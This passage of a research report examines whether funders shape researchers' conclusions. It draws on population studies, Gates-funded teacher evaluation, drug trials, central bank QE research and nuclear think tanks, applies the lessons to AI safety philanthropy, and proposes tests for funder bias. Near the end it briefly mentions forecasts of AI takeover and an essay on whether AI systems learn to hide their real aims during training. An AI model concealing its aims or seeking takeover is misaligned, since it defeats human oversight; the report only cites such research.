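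Fellowships extended the network abroad. In its first five years, the Population Council funded 69 students from 21 countries. Mercedes Concepcion, a statistician from the Philippines, studied at the University of Chicago on a council fellowship. In 1964 Ford set up a population institute at the University of the Philippines and made her its director. President Ferdinand Marcos put her in charge of a government committee on population in 1968. The committee recommended public family planning services, and Marcos signed the policy into law in 1971.

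The council also needed evidence that people wanted these services. By 1970 researchers had completed about 400 surveys in at least 50 countries, asking women what they knew and thought about contraception. The council used the high approval rates to persuade governments to expand their programmes. But the questions were vague, interviewers sometimes steered women towards an answer, and some women said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. Merchant concludes that real demand was probably higher than the council had expected, but almost certainly lower than the surveys suggested.

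### The study that the World Bank wanted

In 1954 Hugh Moore, the inventor of the Dixie Cup, published a pamphlet called "The Population Bomb" to warn American leaders that population growth abroad would lead to communism and war. It convinced Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, that loans to countries with fast-growing populations would be wasted. A pamphlet about American interests was unlikely to persuade those countries, so Black asked Notestein for one that explained why slower population growth would be good for them.

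Notestein replied that he could not write it, because he had no evidence that rapid population growth prevented development. Most rich countries' populations had grown quickly while they industrialised. Black then arranged for the World Bank to pay Notestein's office for a study that would supply the evidence. The demographer Ansley Coale, a former student of Notestein's, and the economist Edgar Hoover published the results in 1958.

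Coale and Hoover could not wait decades to observe what happened in India, so they simulated it:

1. Coale projected India's population 30 years ahead under several different birth rates.
2. Hoover projected the economy for each of these populations. He assumed that households with fewer children would save more, which would pay for more investment.
3. They compared income per person in the different projections.

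Coale's study projected that if the birth rate fell by half, income per person would be 40 percent higher after 30 years, equivalent to about 1.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. But this result depended on the assumption that additional people would not produce enough to offset their consumption. The study also showed only that slower population growth could speed up development, not that population growth would stop it. Coale nevertheless wrote in 1967 that continued high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier to economic and social development."

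A second report gave the argument more authority. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, organised a National Academy of Sciences study with money from the Population Council. He had decided in advance that the study would call for government action on population growth abroad. The panel did little more than repeat Coale and Hoover's results. In 1963, the year the report came out, President Kennedy offered family planning help to any country that asked for it.

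This is good evidence that sponsors commissioned research to support a conclusion they already held, but weaker evidence that foundations bought that conclusion, because the government-owned World Bank paid for the main study. Notestein's refusal to write the pamphlet also shows that a grantee could say no, at least before someone offered to fund a model.

### Whether demographers changed their minds because of the money

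The timing of the grants and of the demographers' changes of view is consistent with funding having changed their conclusions, but it also fits other explanations. Merchant says only that Notestein's change was "likely" a response to the foundation's doubts. Greenhalgh, following the historian Simon Szreter, puts more weight on the Communist victory in China in 1949, which made poor countries' allegiance an urgent American concern. Notestein saw part of the civil war himself, on a mission sponsored by the Rockefeller Foundation. His new argument was in print by July 1948, so events in China may have hardened his view but probably did not start the change. He and Davis were also learning that populations were growing faster than they had expected.

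Davis changed his view even closer to the time of a new grant. In 1948 he moved to Columbia University, began taking research money from the Conservation Foundation, and began arguing that humanity had exceeded the planet's natural limits. The foundation's head had just published a bestseller making the same argument. Very few other demographers ever agreed. In *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, Merchant (2022) argues that historians who overlook the conflict between demographers and environmentalists on this point have created an illusion of scientific consensus.

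Notestein and Davis both continued to believe that economic development would eventually lower birth rates. According to Merchant, they realised that American philanthropists had the money to promote development abroad but lacked the will, so they looked for another way to slow population growth. If that is right, the funders changed the demographers' policy advice more than their theory. Officials who received only the advice would not have known that the demographers still expected development to lower birth rates.

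Demographers trained in France offer a rough comparison. French-speaking countries sent far fewer students to the American centres, and their demographers generally rejected American ideas about population and development. This suggests that where demographers trained affected their conclusions, but it does not isolate the effect of foundation money, because France had its own tradition of encouraging large families.

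The first condition is therefore largely met among demographers who worked on family planning in poor countries, but not across the whole field. Greenhalgh reports that a significant share of demographers never did applied family planning work and never accepted that the programmes were a major cause of falling birth rates.

### What happened to the dissenters

Paul Demeny was the most prominent critic from inside the field. He took his doctorate at Princeton, where, according to Academia Europaea's *Paul Demeny*, his mentors included Notestein and Coale. In a 1988 article he attacked an "industrial mode of research", which favoured results that an agency could standardise and use in any country. Researchers studied how to run family planning programmes and neglected why people wanted the number of children they did. He wrote that social science had become the "handmaiden" of the programmes.

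Demeny mainly criticized the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which by then supplied much of the money for population research. His complaint was more about how funding shaped the questions researchers asked than about how it shaped their conclusions. But the questions affected the conclusions, because researchers who never asked whether jobs or schooling would reduce births more than clinics did were unlikely to discover that they would.

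Demeny kept his position, and in 1975 he founded *Population and Development Review*, a journal open to other views, inside the Population Council. The council therefore paid for some of the best-known criticism of the consensus it had helped to create. Greenhalgh, who worked at the council for a decade and served on the journal's editorial committee, thinks the journal broadened research but failed to weaken the consensus on family planning.

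Students who criticised the field had a harder time. In 1969 a group of them started the journal *Concerned Demography*, which accused population centres of discouraging criticism for fear of losing contracts. Michigan's centre refused to let its students prepare an issue there, and the president of the professional association suggested that dissidents could leave. The journal closed in 1974 after thirteen issues, several hundred dollars in debt, while the established field was receiving millions. The journal also had organisational problems, and some of its writing was easy to dismiss as youthful excess. Several universities later hired the students, who mostly stopped protesting.

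In their 1986 history of the Ford Foundation's contribution to limiting population growth, the demographers John and Pat Caldwell recorded students' reports of a "hidden curriculum" meant to convert them to family planning. Their account suggests that Ford's centres influenced beliefs through training, without anyone having to threaten to withdraw a grant. John Kantner, president of the demographers' professional association in 1982, said of his colleagues that in the war on population growth, "truth often fell before expediency."

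The second condition is only partly met. Junior critics found little support, but senior critics kept good jobs and could publish. In 1967 Davis himself used the journal *Science* to criticise the reliance on family planning, although he thought the programmes were too weak to control population growth and wanted governments to go further.

### The disputes at Bucharest and Cairo

The first big public challenge to the consensus came at the United Nations' World Population Conference in Bucharest in 1974. The Rockefeller Archive Center recounts that officers from Ford and the Population Council arrived hoping for agreement on the dangers of rapid population growth, but met delegates who blamed poverty on an unfair world economy. Karan Singh, who spoke for India, told the conference that "development is the best contraceptive." Latin American economists had already been attacking Coale and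 Hoover's argument for several years.

Singh's slogan was close to what Notestein had believed in 1945. John D. Rockefeller 3rd told the same conference that population policy had to be part of general economic and social development. By then, 125 countries had government family planning programmes. India and China both criticised the American position at Bucharest but later adopted more coercive policies at home. The dispute was as much about who should set priorities for poor countries as about whether the programmes worked.

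Defenders of population control programmes point out that many governments wanted them. India included family planning in its first five-year plan and asked the Population Council for help. Middle-class campaigners in Jamaica and Peru had their own reasons for promoting birth control. In a 1976 UN survey, 74 of 116 developing countries said they directly supported family planning services. This is strong evidence that foundations did not simply impose the policy.

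But a government's demand for lower birth rates is different from a woman's wish for contraception. Officials and middle-class campaigners often wanted the poor especially to have fewer children. The historian Matthew Connelly is more critical of the movement than the Caldwells. He describes it as a collection of agencies that did not have "to answer to anyone in particular." He found that a participant at a Population Council conference had praised the coil, a contraceptive that stays in the womb, because "once the damn thing is in the patient cannot change her mind."

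The next big turning point was the 1994 conference in Cairo, where campaigners for women's health persuaded governments to put women's rights and control over their fertility at the centre of population policy. The campaigners allied with supporters of family planning against the Vatican's delegation, so the conference changed the programmes' purpose more than it rejected them.

Neither conference settled the factual questions. The evidence on whether population growth holds back development has moved back and forth. In the late 1960s, economists found almost no correlation between population growth and growth in income per person in poor countries. In a 1986 report, the National Academy of Sciences judged the harm from population growth to be modest and dependent on local conditions. But data and models since the 1990s have shown that falling birth rates can raise incomes, partly because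 a larger share of the population is of working age. Coale and Hoover were probably right about the direction of the effect, but the claim that population growth was a near-total barrier to development was wrong.

The evidence on the programmes is also disputed. The economist Lant Pritchett found in 1994 that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in birth rates between countries, and that access to contraception added little. Some demographers have criticised his analysis. The third condition is therefore met for the strongest claims of the 1960s, but not for the general idea that slower population growth and access to contraception can help poor countries.

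### The Gates Foundation and teacher evaluation

American school reformers in the 2000s wanted to judge teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores improved. Schools would use the ratings to decide whom to train, promote, pay more or dismiss. The Gates Foundation was one of the most important supporters of this approach. The federal government adopted the idea in Race to the Top, a competition for education grants that President Obama announced in 2009.

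*How the Political Economy of Knowledge Production Shapes Education Policy* (Reckhow, Tompkins-Stange and Galey-Horn, 2021) examined how the idea of teacher evaluation spread, using congressional testimony on teacher quality from 2003 to 2015 and 60 interviews with people in influential positions. Witnesses whose groups had received philanthropic grants were more likely to support teacher evaluation. The paper attributes this to the organisations and money that connect research with advocacy. A legislator who hears the same recommendation from several groups may think they reached it independently, even if they share funders.

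Foundations may have chosen groups that already supported evaluation, and committees chose which groups to invite, so the finding doesn't show that grants changed anyone's mind. Advocates' testimony is also a poor measure of what education researchers believed. The first condition is therefore met among funded advocates but much less clearly among researchers.

### RAND's evaluation of the Intensive Partnerships

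The foundation's largest test of the idea was the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, which it designed itself. The programme began in 2009 in three school districts (Hillsborough County in Florida, Memphis and Pittsburgh) and four organisations that run charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently managed. Each site rated its teachers using classroom observations and a measure of pupils' progress, and was meant to use the ratings in hiring, training, pay and dismissals. The main goal was to help more low-income minority students finish high school and enter college.

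The foundation asked RAND and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme. Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, describe six years of work on how the sites used the ratings and how their students did. An interim report, *The Impact on Students of the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching*, used two methods of comparison. The simpler one, difference in differences, can be written as:

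Effect = (change at participating schools) − (change at similar schools elsewhere)

If scores rose by five points at participating schools and four points at the others, the estimated effect would be one point. The second method builds a comparison group by weighting the other schools so that, together, they resemble the participating schools before the programme began.

The sites spent $597 million on the programme from 2009 to 2016, according to a 2019 summary by Stecher and colleagues. The Gates Foundation supplied $237 million, or 40 percent, and the rest came mostly from the sites' own budgets, federal grants and other local sources. Staff time spent on evaluations cost another $73 million or so in 2014–15 alone, according to Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*.

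The sites did set up the rating systems, but the results for students were disappointing:

- Nearly all teachers got good ratings. By the end, most sites classed only 1 or 2 percent as ineffective.
- Ineffective teachers became more likely to leave, but effective teachers were no more likely to stay.
- Low-income minority students did not get better access to effective teachers.
- Test scores and graduation rates were mostly no better than at similar schools. High school English improved in Pittsburgh and the charter schools, while mathematics in grades 3 to 8 got worse in the charter schools.

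In an interim report from the same evaluation two years earlier, Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg (2016) found recent improvement in five of six estimates and suggested that the reforms might be starting to work. The final report did not confirm this.

The evaluation has a significant weakness because three of the four states introduced their own teacher evaluation rules during the programme. The comparison schools were trying some of the same things, so RAND measured only what the programme added to those reforms. But the state reforms do not seem to have done much either. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues found no average effect on achievement, high school graduation or college enrolment. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in achievement or one percentage point in graduation. RAND is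 therefore unlikely to have missed a large benefit that its comparison schools shared.

People drew different conclusions. Critics of test-based ratings felt vindicated. The Albert Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire* agreed that advocates had promised far too much, but warned against dismissing evaluation reform as a whole. Someone who had taken part in the Obama administration's policy work wrote in Education Next's *The Teacher Evaluation Revamp, In Hindsight* that the reforms had improved achievement in some districts. RAND could not say whether the idea was wrong or the sites had carried it out badly. No site fully put the planned changes in pay, training and staffing into practice.

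The third condition is met, at least for the promise of large gains across many schools, but the second is not. The Gates Foundation paid for the evaluation that found little benefit, and RAND published it with the foundation's name attached. Opponents also had other sources of support. The Shanker Institute, for example, has close ties to the American Federation of Teachers, a large union with its own income from members. If money changed conclusions in this field, it changed those of advocates, not those of the evaluators the foundation hired.

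### What governments did

Government involvement makes it harder to attribute either consensus to foundations. USAID's budget for population control grew from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972, and the agency became a major funder of demographic research. A demographer who supported family planning in 1975 could have been following the foundations, the American government or the evidence. In 1984 the Reagan administration broke with the consensus, declaring that population growth did not necessarily harm development. It relied partly on work by the economist Julian Simon, whom few demographers agreed with.

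In education, governments adopted the reforms before anyone had good evidence about their results. Most states revised their evaluation policies while competing for about $4 billion in the first year of Race to the Top, according to *Teacher Evaluation Is Stuck in the Past* (Gabriel and Woulfin, 2018). RAND's final report came out nine years after the competition began. *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (2023) attributes part of the enthusiasm to selective use of research and notes that politicians of very different views endorsed the policy. Several sites kept their new systems after the disappointing results, in some cases because state law now required them.

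The two cases suggest different risks for AI safety policy. Like Coale and Hoover, researchers who estimate how much a law would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe have to model a future nobody has observed, so their answers depend heavily on assumptions. If one funder pays for most of the models, outsiders need to check where those assumptions came from. Coefficient could follow the Gates Foundation's example by paying for independent evaluations of the policies its grantees promote. That would be easiest for policies whose results can be counted, such as incident reporting, and it would help most if the evaluators finished before many governments copied the policy.

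## Studies that measure whether funding changes findings

Medical researchers can compare funders far more directly than historians of population studies can, because companies, governments and charities often pay for separate trials of similar drugs. Most trial reports name their funder, and many trials in the same area are similar enough that researchers can pool the results. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have used such comparisons in hundreds of published studies of industry influence, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

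A thorough test for a conclusion effect has four steps:

1. Pick a question that several kinds of funder have paid people to answer, such as whether a class of drugs works.
2. Sort the studies by funder and count how many in each group favour the product.
3. Compare the quality of the two groups, so that a difference in skill does not pass for bias.
4. Search for studies that someone finished but never published.

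Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio:

Risk ratio = (share of industry-funded studies that favour the product) / (share of other studies that favour it)

A ratio of 1 means that the two groups favour the product equally often.

The search for unpublished work matters because a funder can bias the published record without changing any study. Suppose a company pays for 100 trials and half of them favour its drug. It publishes all 50 favourable trials but only 25 of the others, so 67 percent of its published trials are favourable. If independent trials also split evenly and are all published, the risk ratio is 0.67/0.50, or 1.33, even though every trial was conducted honestly.

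Missing results are especially hard to make up for when one funder dominates. *Negative pressure wound therapy* examined trials of suction treatment for wounds. One manufacturer had sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials, which is close to Coefficient's share of listed AI safety funding in 2025. The available data were too limited to show whether this had affected the findings.

### Drug and device trials

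Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published the largest synthesis, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017). The review combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95 percent range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
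| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Patients and staff adequately kept unaware of who got the treatment | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent studies reach a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 implies that 67 percent of industry-sponsored studies do. The 2012 version of the review gave a similar ratio, 1.32. But Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate quality. The four papers on harms are too few to show anything.

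On standard quality checks, the sponsored trials did about as well as the others at assigning patients randomly and keeping track of them, and better at keeping people unaware of who got the treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore inferred a bias that these checks miss. A company can, for example, test its drug against a weak alternative or choose the more flattering of two analyses. Alternatively, companies may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would raise their success rate without any bias. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain that way, because it is found by comparing each study's conclusions with its own results.

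Some reported effects look much larger because they are odds ratios rather than risk ratios. Odds are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of unfavourable ones. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found an odds ratio of 2.9 for trials funded only by industry, compared with trials funded jointly by industry and others. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials with industry funding alone (279 of 303) and 80 percent of those with mixed funding (85 of 106), a risk ratio of only 1.15. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a well-known finding from nutrition science that industry funding makes the odds of a favourable conclusion seven times as high. The share of favourable conclusions may differ by much less than that.

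Not every branch of medicine shows the pattern. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven earlier studies of surgery. Five found that industry-sponsored trials had more positive outcomes and six did not. Only two had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a study of trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre, also found no significant link between funder and conclusion. However, 32 of 40 industry-sponsored trials were positive, compared with 7 of 11 that declared other funding, a risk ratio of 1.26, which is close to Cochrane's average. Because the comparison group had only 11 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the study could easily have missed a bias of the usual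 size.

### Central banks and bond buying

Central banks are a somewhat closer match for a foundation than drug companies are, because they have no drug to sell. Since the 2008 financial crisis, many have bought bonds on a huge scale to support their economies, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Their own economists study whether it works. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared the findings of central bank and academic researchers across 54 studies of the United States, Britain and the euro area.

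Two pairs of economists separately recorded each study's main estimate, then settled their disagreements. The team's basic equation can be written as:

Estimated effect of QE = country + β × share of authors at central banks + controls + error

The controls are the number of authors and their experience. β is the gap between a paper written entirely by central bankers and one written entirely by academics.

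The average study estimated that QE raised economic output by 1.57 percent at its peak, and estimates in central bank papers were 0.72 percentage points higher than those in academic papers. For prices, the average was 1.42 percent and the gap was 1.28 points. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. The gap was similar among papers in peer-reviewed journals and remained when the team accounted for the type of economic model, but it was less certain when they compared only papers on the same bond-buying programme. They found no sign that researchers favoured their own bank's programme over another's, though few papers allowed that test.

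To look for a reason, Fabo and colleagues followed 27 central bank authors who later had a recorded career update, and ranked their jobs on a six-point scale. Authors who estimated an output effect one standard deviation larger rose about 0.6 ranks more on average, a bit more than half the step from economist to senior economist. The link was not significant when the team added authors with no recorded update within five years, and there was no link between inflation estimates and career changes.

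The heads of research at 24 central banks also answered a survey. At nine banks, management reviewed every research paper before release, and at 17 it at least sometimes assigned topics. Managers can improve a paper as well as slant it, so these answers show only that they had an opportunity to influence findings. Germany's central bank is a more telling case because its leaders publicly opposed QE. Its researchers estimated a peak effect on output 0.88 points below the academics' estimate, while researchers at other central banks estimated larger effects than the academics did. However, only two German papers covered output.

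Selection could explain the whole pattern, because people who believe in economic intervention may prefer to work at central banks while sceptics may stay in universities. Fabo and colleagues say that their evidence is not causal.

The size of the gap is also in dispute. Weale and Wieladek pointed out in *Fifty shades of QE revisited* that a few very high estimates, all from central bank authors, accounted for much of it. Ordinary regression squares each error, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. When Weale and Wieladek used methods that limit this, the gap fell by more than half and was no longer significant in most tests. Central bankers still used more positive language in their summaries.

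Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied in *Fifty shades of QE* that the extreme papers deserve their weight, because most had appeared in respectable journals and officials such as Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, had relied on some of them in speeches. They re-estimated the gap in estimated output effects at many points in the distribution. It was positive everywhere, rising from 0.77 points near the bottom to 1.87 near the top, but mostly not statistically significant. The typical central bank paper may therefore differ little from an academic one, but a legislator who hears about only the most striking papers would still get an optimistic picture.

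Both sides of this argument had ties to central banks. Weale and Wieladek had written some of the papers in the sample, including one from when both worked at the Bank of England. Fabo works for Slovakia's central bank and Jančoková for the European Central Bank, so their critical findings went against their employers' interests.

### Nuclear policy think tanks

Think tanks are closer still to AI safety policy, because their analysts give advice and depend on renewed grants. Egeland and Pelopidas studied 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy think tanks in 2022 and interviewed analysts and grant managers. All 45 acknowledged money from nuclear weapons contractors, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas describe three ways in which donors influence the work:

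- Censorship was rare. One analyst's entire project ended after a major funder intervened.
- Self-censorship was common. Most of the analysts admitted to it, and several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare off donors.
- Choosing whom and what to fund mattered most, because donors could shape the debate without touching anyone's text.

The interviews include details that a regression would miss. A grant manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapons systems said the company funded think tanks to improve its brand and hoped recipients would think twice before criticising it. The manager had little interest in the research. In Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023), another analyst describes being told to write about terrorists instead of government militarism. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think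 tank with its own positions in these debates.

This is good evidence that self-censorship happens, but not of how much there is. All 45 think tanks took such money, so there was no unfunded group to compare them with. Most did not disclose exact amounts, and for some the money was a small part of the budget. Analysts with a grievance may also have been more willing to talk. Egeland and Pelopidas write that they value the work of many of these think tanks, and that their main concern is the makeup of the field as a whole. Most of what they describe is therefore an agenda effect or a selection effect.

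The donors in these studies also had a stake in the findings. Foundations that pay for nuclear policy work, as the MacArthur Foundation did, have no weapons contracts to protect, but their grantees still have to worry about getting the next grant.

### Arata Kochi and the Gates Foundation

The closest match to AI safety is a complaint about the Gates Foundation, which has no product to sell. Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's head of malaria, made the complaint in a memo to its director general in late 2007. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008) reported the memo in *The New York Times*. The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year.

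Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with each person's funding linked to that of others in the group. He said this gave them reason to protect one another's work, which made it hard to find independent reviewers. He did not accuse anyone of faking results. He also called the foundation's decision-making "a closed internal process".

Kochi's main example was a plan to give babies an old malaria drug, Fansidar, when they came for vaccinations. Early studies showed about 25 percent fewer malaria cases. But each dose protected for only a month, resistance was spreading, and the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions. Kochi said the foundation and scientists it backed met his agency's doubts with "intense and aggressive opposition".

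Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that the foundation did not second-guess scientists or hold them captive. "We encourage a lot of external review," he said. He did not know the details of the Fansidar dispute but said that researchers often differ about what their findings mean for policy. The World Health Organization also distanced itself from the memo. Its spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department and said that the organization's policy committees included people without Gates funding.

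Another critic, the health policy expert Amir Attaran, thought Kochi was "dead right" about the groupthink but blamed it more on the manner of the foundation's malaria chief than on fear of the foundation. Christopher Murray, who headed a new foundation-funded health statistics institute, argued that the World Health Organization also had a problem with independence, because its member countries pressured it.

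Kochi was well placed to see the problem, but he was also defending his agency's territory and had a history of conflict with donors. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) reported an accusation that he had rushed out a dubious report of falling child deaths. The memo could still be right, but McNeil's article lacks the evidence needed to check his claim about reviewers, such as a count of how often Gates-funded scientists reviewed each other's proposals.

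### What carries over to a foundation

| Evidence | Strength as a measure of changed conclusions | Resemblance to a foundation with no product |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane review of drug and device studies | Strongest: thousands of trials and a stable estimate | Low: the sponsor profits from a good result |
| Central bank and academic studies of QE | Moderate: same question and open data, but a disputed gap | Medium: no profit, but banks judge their own policy and employ the researchers |
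| Nuclear think tank interviews | Weak on size, useful on how influence works | Medium: analysts need renewals, but donors have a stake |
| Kochi memo | Weakest: one official's complaint | High: a dominant foundation and a field of grantees |

The best-measured funding bias is that of drug companies, which are the funders least like Coefficient. A drug company loses sales when a trial fails, so Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 should not be used as an estimate for AI safety. A foundation that learns early that a policy does not work can spend its money on something else, which is one reason the Gates Foundation could commission a critical evaluation of its own teaching programme.

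A foundation's staff can still become attached to a strategy, much as central bankers may to a policy they helped choose. Researchers who need their grants renewed have a motive to avoid unwelcome findings, whether or not the funder would punish them. Fabo and colleagues make the same point about central bank economists, who might shade their results because of a threat that is not real. It is reasonable to guess that foundations usually change researchers' conclusions less than drug companies do, and that more of their influence comes from selecting whom to fund. None of the four bodies of evidence tests that guess directly.

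### Evidence on AI safety conclusions

No published study appears to compare AI safety researchers' risk estimates, timelines or policy advice by funder. The nearest work is about technology companies, and most of it does not measure whether funding changes findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares citation patterns by funding source. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that companies have an extra advantage in this field because they control the data that independent researchers would need to check claims about their products.

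Disclosure is also patchy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The five included a Meta vice president and founders of several AI companies. The medical method depends on knowing who paid whom, so gaps like this would weaken any similar count in AI policy.

In a few cases, people have contradicted the main funder without losing its support. The clearest is that of the Forecasting Research Institute, which held a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause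 human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' was 3 percent.

Some staff at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, were far more worried. Ajeya Cotra, one of its programme officers, argued in a 2022 report that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with the most straightforward methods, according to Open Philanthropy's summary. Her claim is conditional and concerns a different outcome, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference in outlook is clear.

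Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, but in December 2022, after it ended, recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. The institute published the low estimates the following year, while it was a grantee. That counts against the crude charge that the funder pays only for alarming answers. We can learn little from it about whether money changes forecasts, because the participants had finished forecasting before the grant.

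Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, so the institute's later accuracy check has not settled who was right about extinction either. Such short-run questions may be a poor guide to that dispute.

Open Philanthropy has also paid directly for disagreement, awarding $225,000 in a 2023 contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a prize for arguing that low interest rates showed that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Another winner, David Wheaton, argued that AI systems were very unlikely to learn by default to hide their real aims during training. But a think tank that needs its grant renewed every two years may feel less free than a contest entrant to tell the funder that its strategy is mistaken.

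### A study that would test for bias

A direct test could start with people who apply to Coefficient for grants in AI policy. Before any decision, outside researchers would ask all of them about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the likely date of human-level AI, and their support for ten policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers would keep the answers from the funder. Coefficient's grantmakers would answer the same questions, also under seal, to record the funder's view. Their answers might vary widely. In a survey from about 2021, four Open Philanthropy staff put the chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future at 50, 50, 35 and 6 percent. The study would therefore need questions on which the grantmakers mostly agree.

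The comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Two years later the researchers would repeat the survey and calculate a difference in differences, as in RAND's evaluation of the Gates teaching programme:

Effect = (fall in funded applicants' distance from the funder's view) − (fall in rejected applicants' distance from it)

Suppose the funded and rejected groups both start 30 points from the funder's average score on the policy questions. The funded group ends 22 points away and the rejected group 27. The funded group has moved 8 points closer and the rejected group 3, so the effect of funding is 5 points towards the funder.

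Those 5 points would not prove that people changed their conclusions to please a funder. Grantees also get two years to study the subject, which might have changed their minds whoever funded them. A third group, people who missed Coefficient's grant but found similar funding elsewhere, would help to separate the two explanations. If Coefficient's grantees moved towards its view and the third group did not, that would indicate bias. A result near zero would count against bias only if its range of uncertainty were narrow.

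The main obstacle is finding enough people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect, or about 63 in each group for a 10-point effect. One grant round is unlikely to include 250 applicants who narrowly missed funding, so the study would need several rounds or several funders.

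A smaller experiment could randomise the funder. Coefficient and a foundation with a different recorded view would each pay for 30 reports on the same question, such as how much compulsory incident reporting would reduce serious AI accidents. Teams would be assigned to a foundation at random, and all would get the same data and budget. Reviewers who did not know which foundation had funded each report would score its conclusions, and both foundations would agree in advance to publish every report. A consistent difference between the two groups would be strong evidence that funding changes conclusions, because random assignment prevents foundations from choosing teams that already agree with them. The experiment could still miss the pressure that long-term grantees feel, because a team on a single contract has less to lose than an organisation that has depended on one funder for a decade.

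## Why funding affects who is believed

Even if careful experiments found no bias in AI safety research, outsiders might still distrust the researchers because of who pays them. Perceived legitimacy is whether outsiders accept a group as an honest and proper voice on policy. It is separate from whether the group is independent, meaning that its funder cannot change what it publishes, and from whether the group is right, meaning that the evidence supports its claims.

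Honesty, trust and accuracy do not always go together. Someone who judged RAND's evaluation of the Gates teaching programme only by its funder would have expected praise, but the evaluation was critical. A group with no outside money can be honest and trusted and still be mistaken.

### When ten groups count as fewer

Agreement among several groups is weaker evidence if they share a funder, because they may also share mistakes. Statisticians use a formula for this when they average several estimates:

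Effective number of voices = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of groups and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Ten groups with unrelated errors count as ten. If ρ is 0.1 they count as 5.3, and if it is 0.3 they count as 2.7. At that correlation more groups add little, since even a thousand would count as only 3.3.

A funder's share of the money does not measure ρ. Selection by one funder can make groups' errors more alike, but so can shared training or data. A funder that deliberately supported people who disagree could make their errors less alike.

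Most legislators cannot redo a forecast of AI risk, so they have to consider the forecaster's record and motives. For them, funding is weak evidence about reliability, and it should matter less the easier the work is to check. The usual objection is that a calculation is right or wrong whoever paid for it, and that rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. This is a good objection for readers who can check the calculation.

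Readers sometimes discount rigorous research because of who funded it. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The quality of the trial and the stated funder varied at random. Naming a company as the funder, rather than a government agency, roughly halved the odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug. The doctors marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones. They had some reason to be wary of drug companies, so the effect may not be as large for a foundation with nothing to sell.

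### Pew and campaign finance reform

In 2002 Congress passed the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, often called McCain-Feingold. The law banned "soft money" (political party donations that escaped federal limits) and restricted election advertising that groups presented as discussion of issues.

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a Philadelphia foundation, had worked towards campaign finance reform since 1996. An expert who took part describes the strategy in Pew's *Juice Worth the Squeeze* (2004). Pew supported meetings where specialists dropped older demands, such as spending limits, for a narrower agenda that might pass. It paid the League of Women Voters to promote that agenda and funded university research on political advertising. Its grants also brought business, religious and minority groups into the debate.

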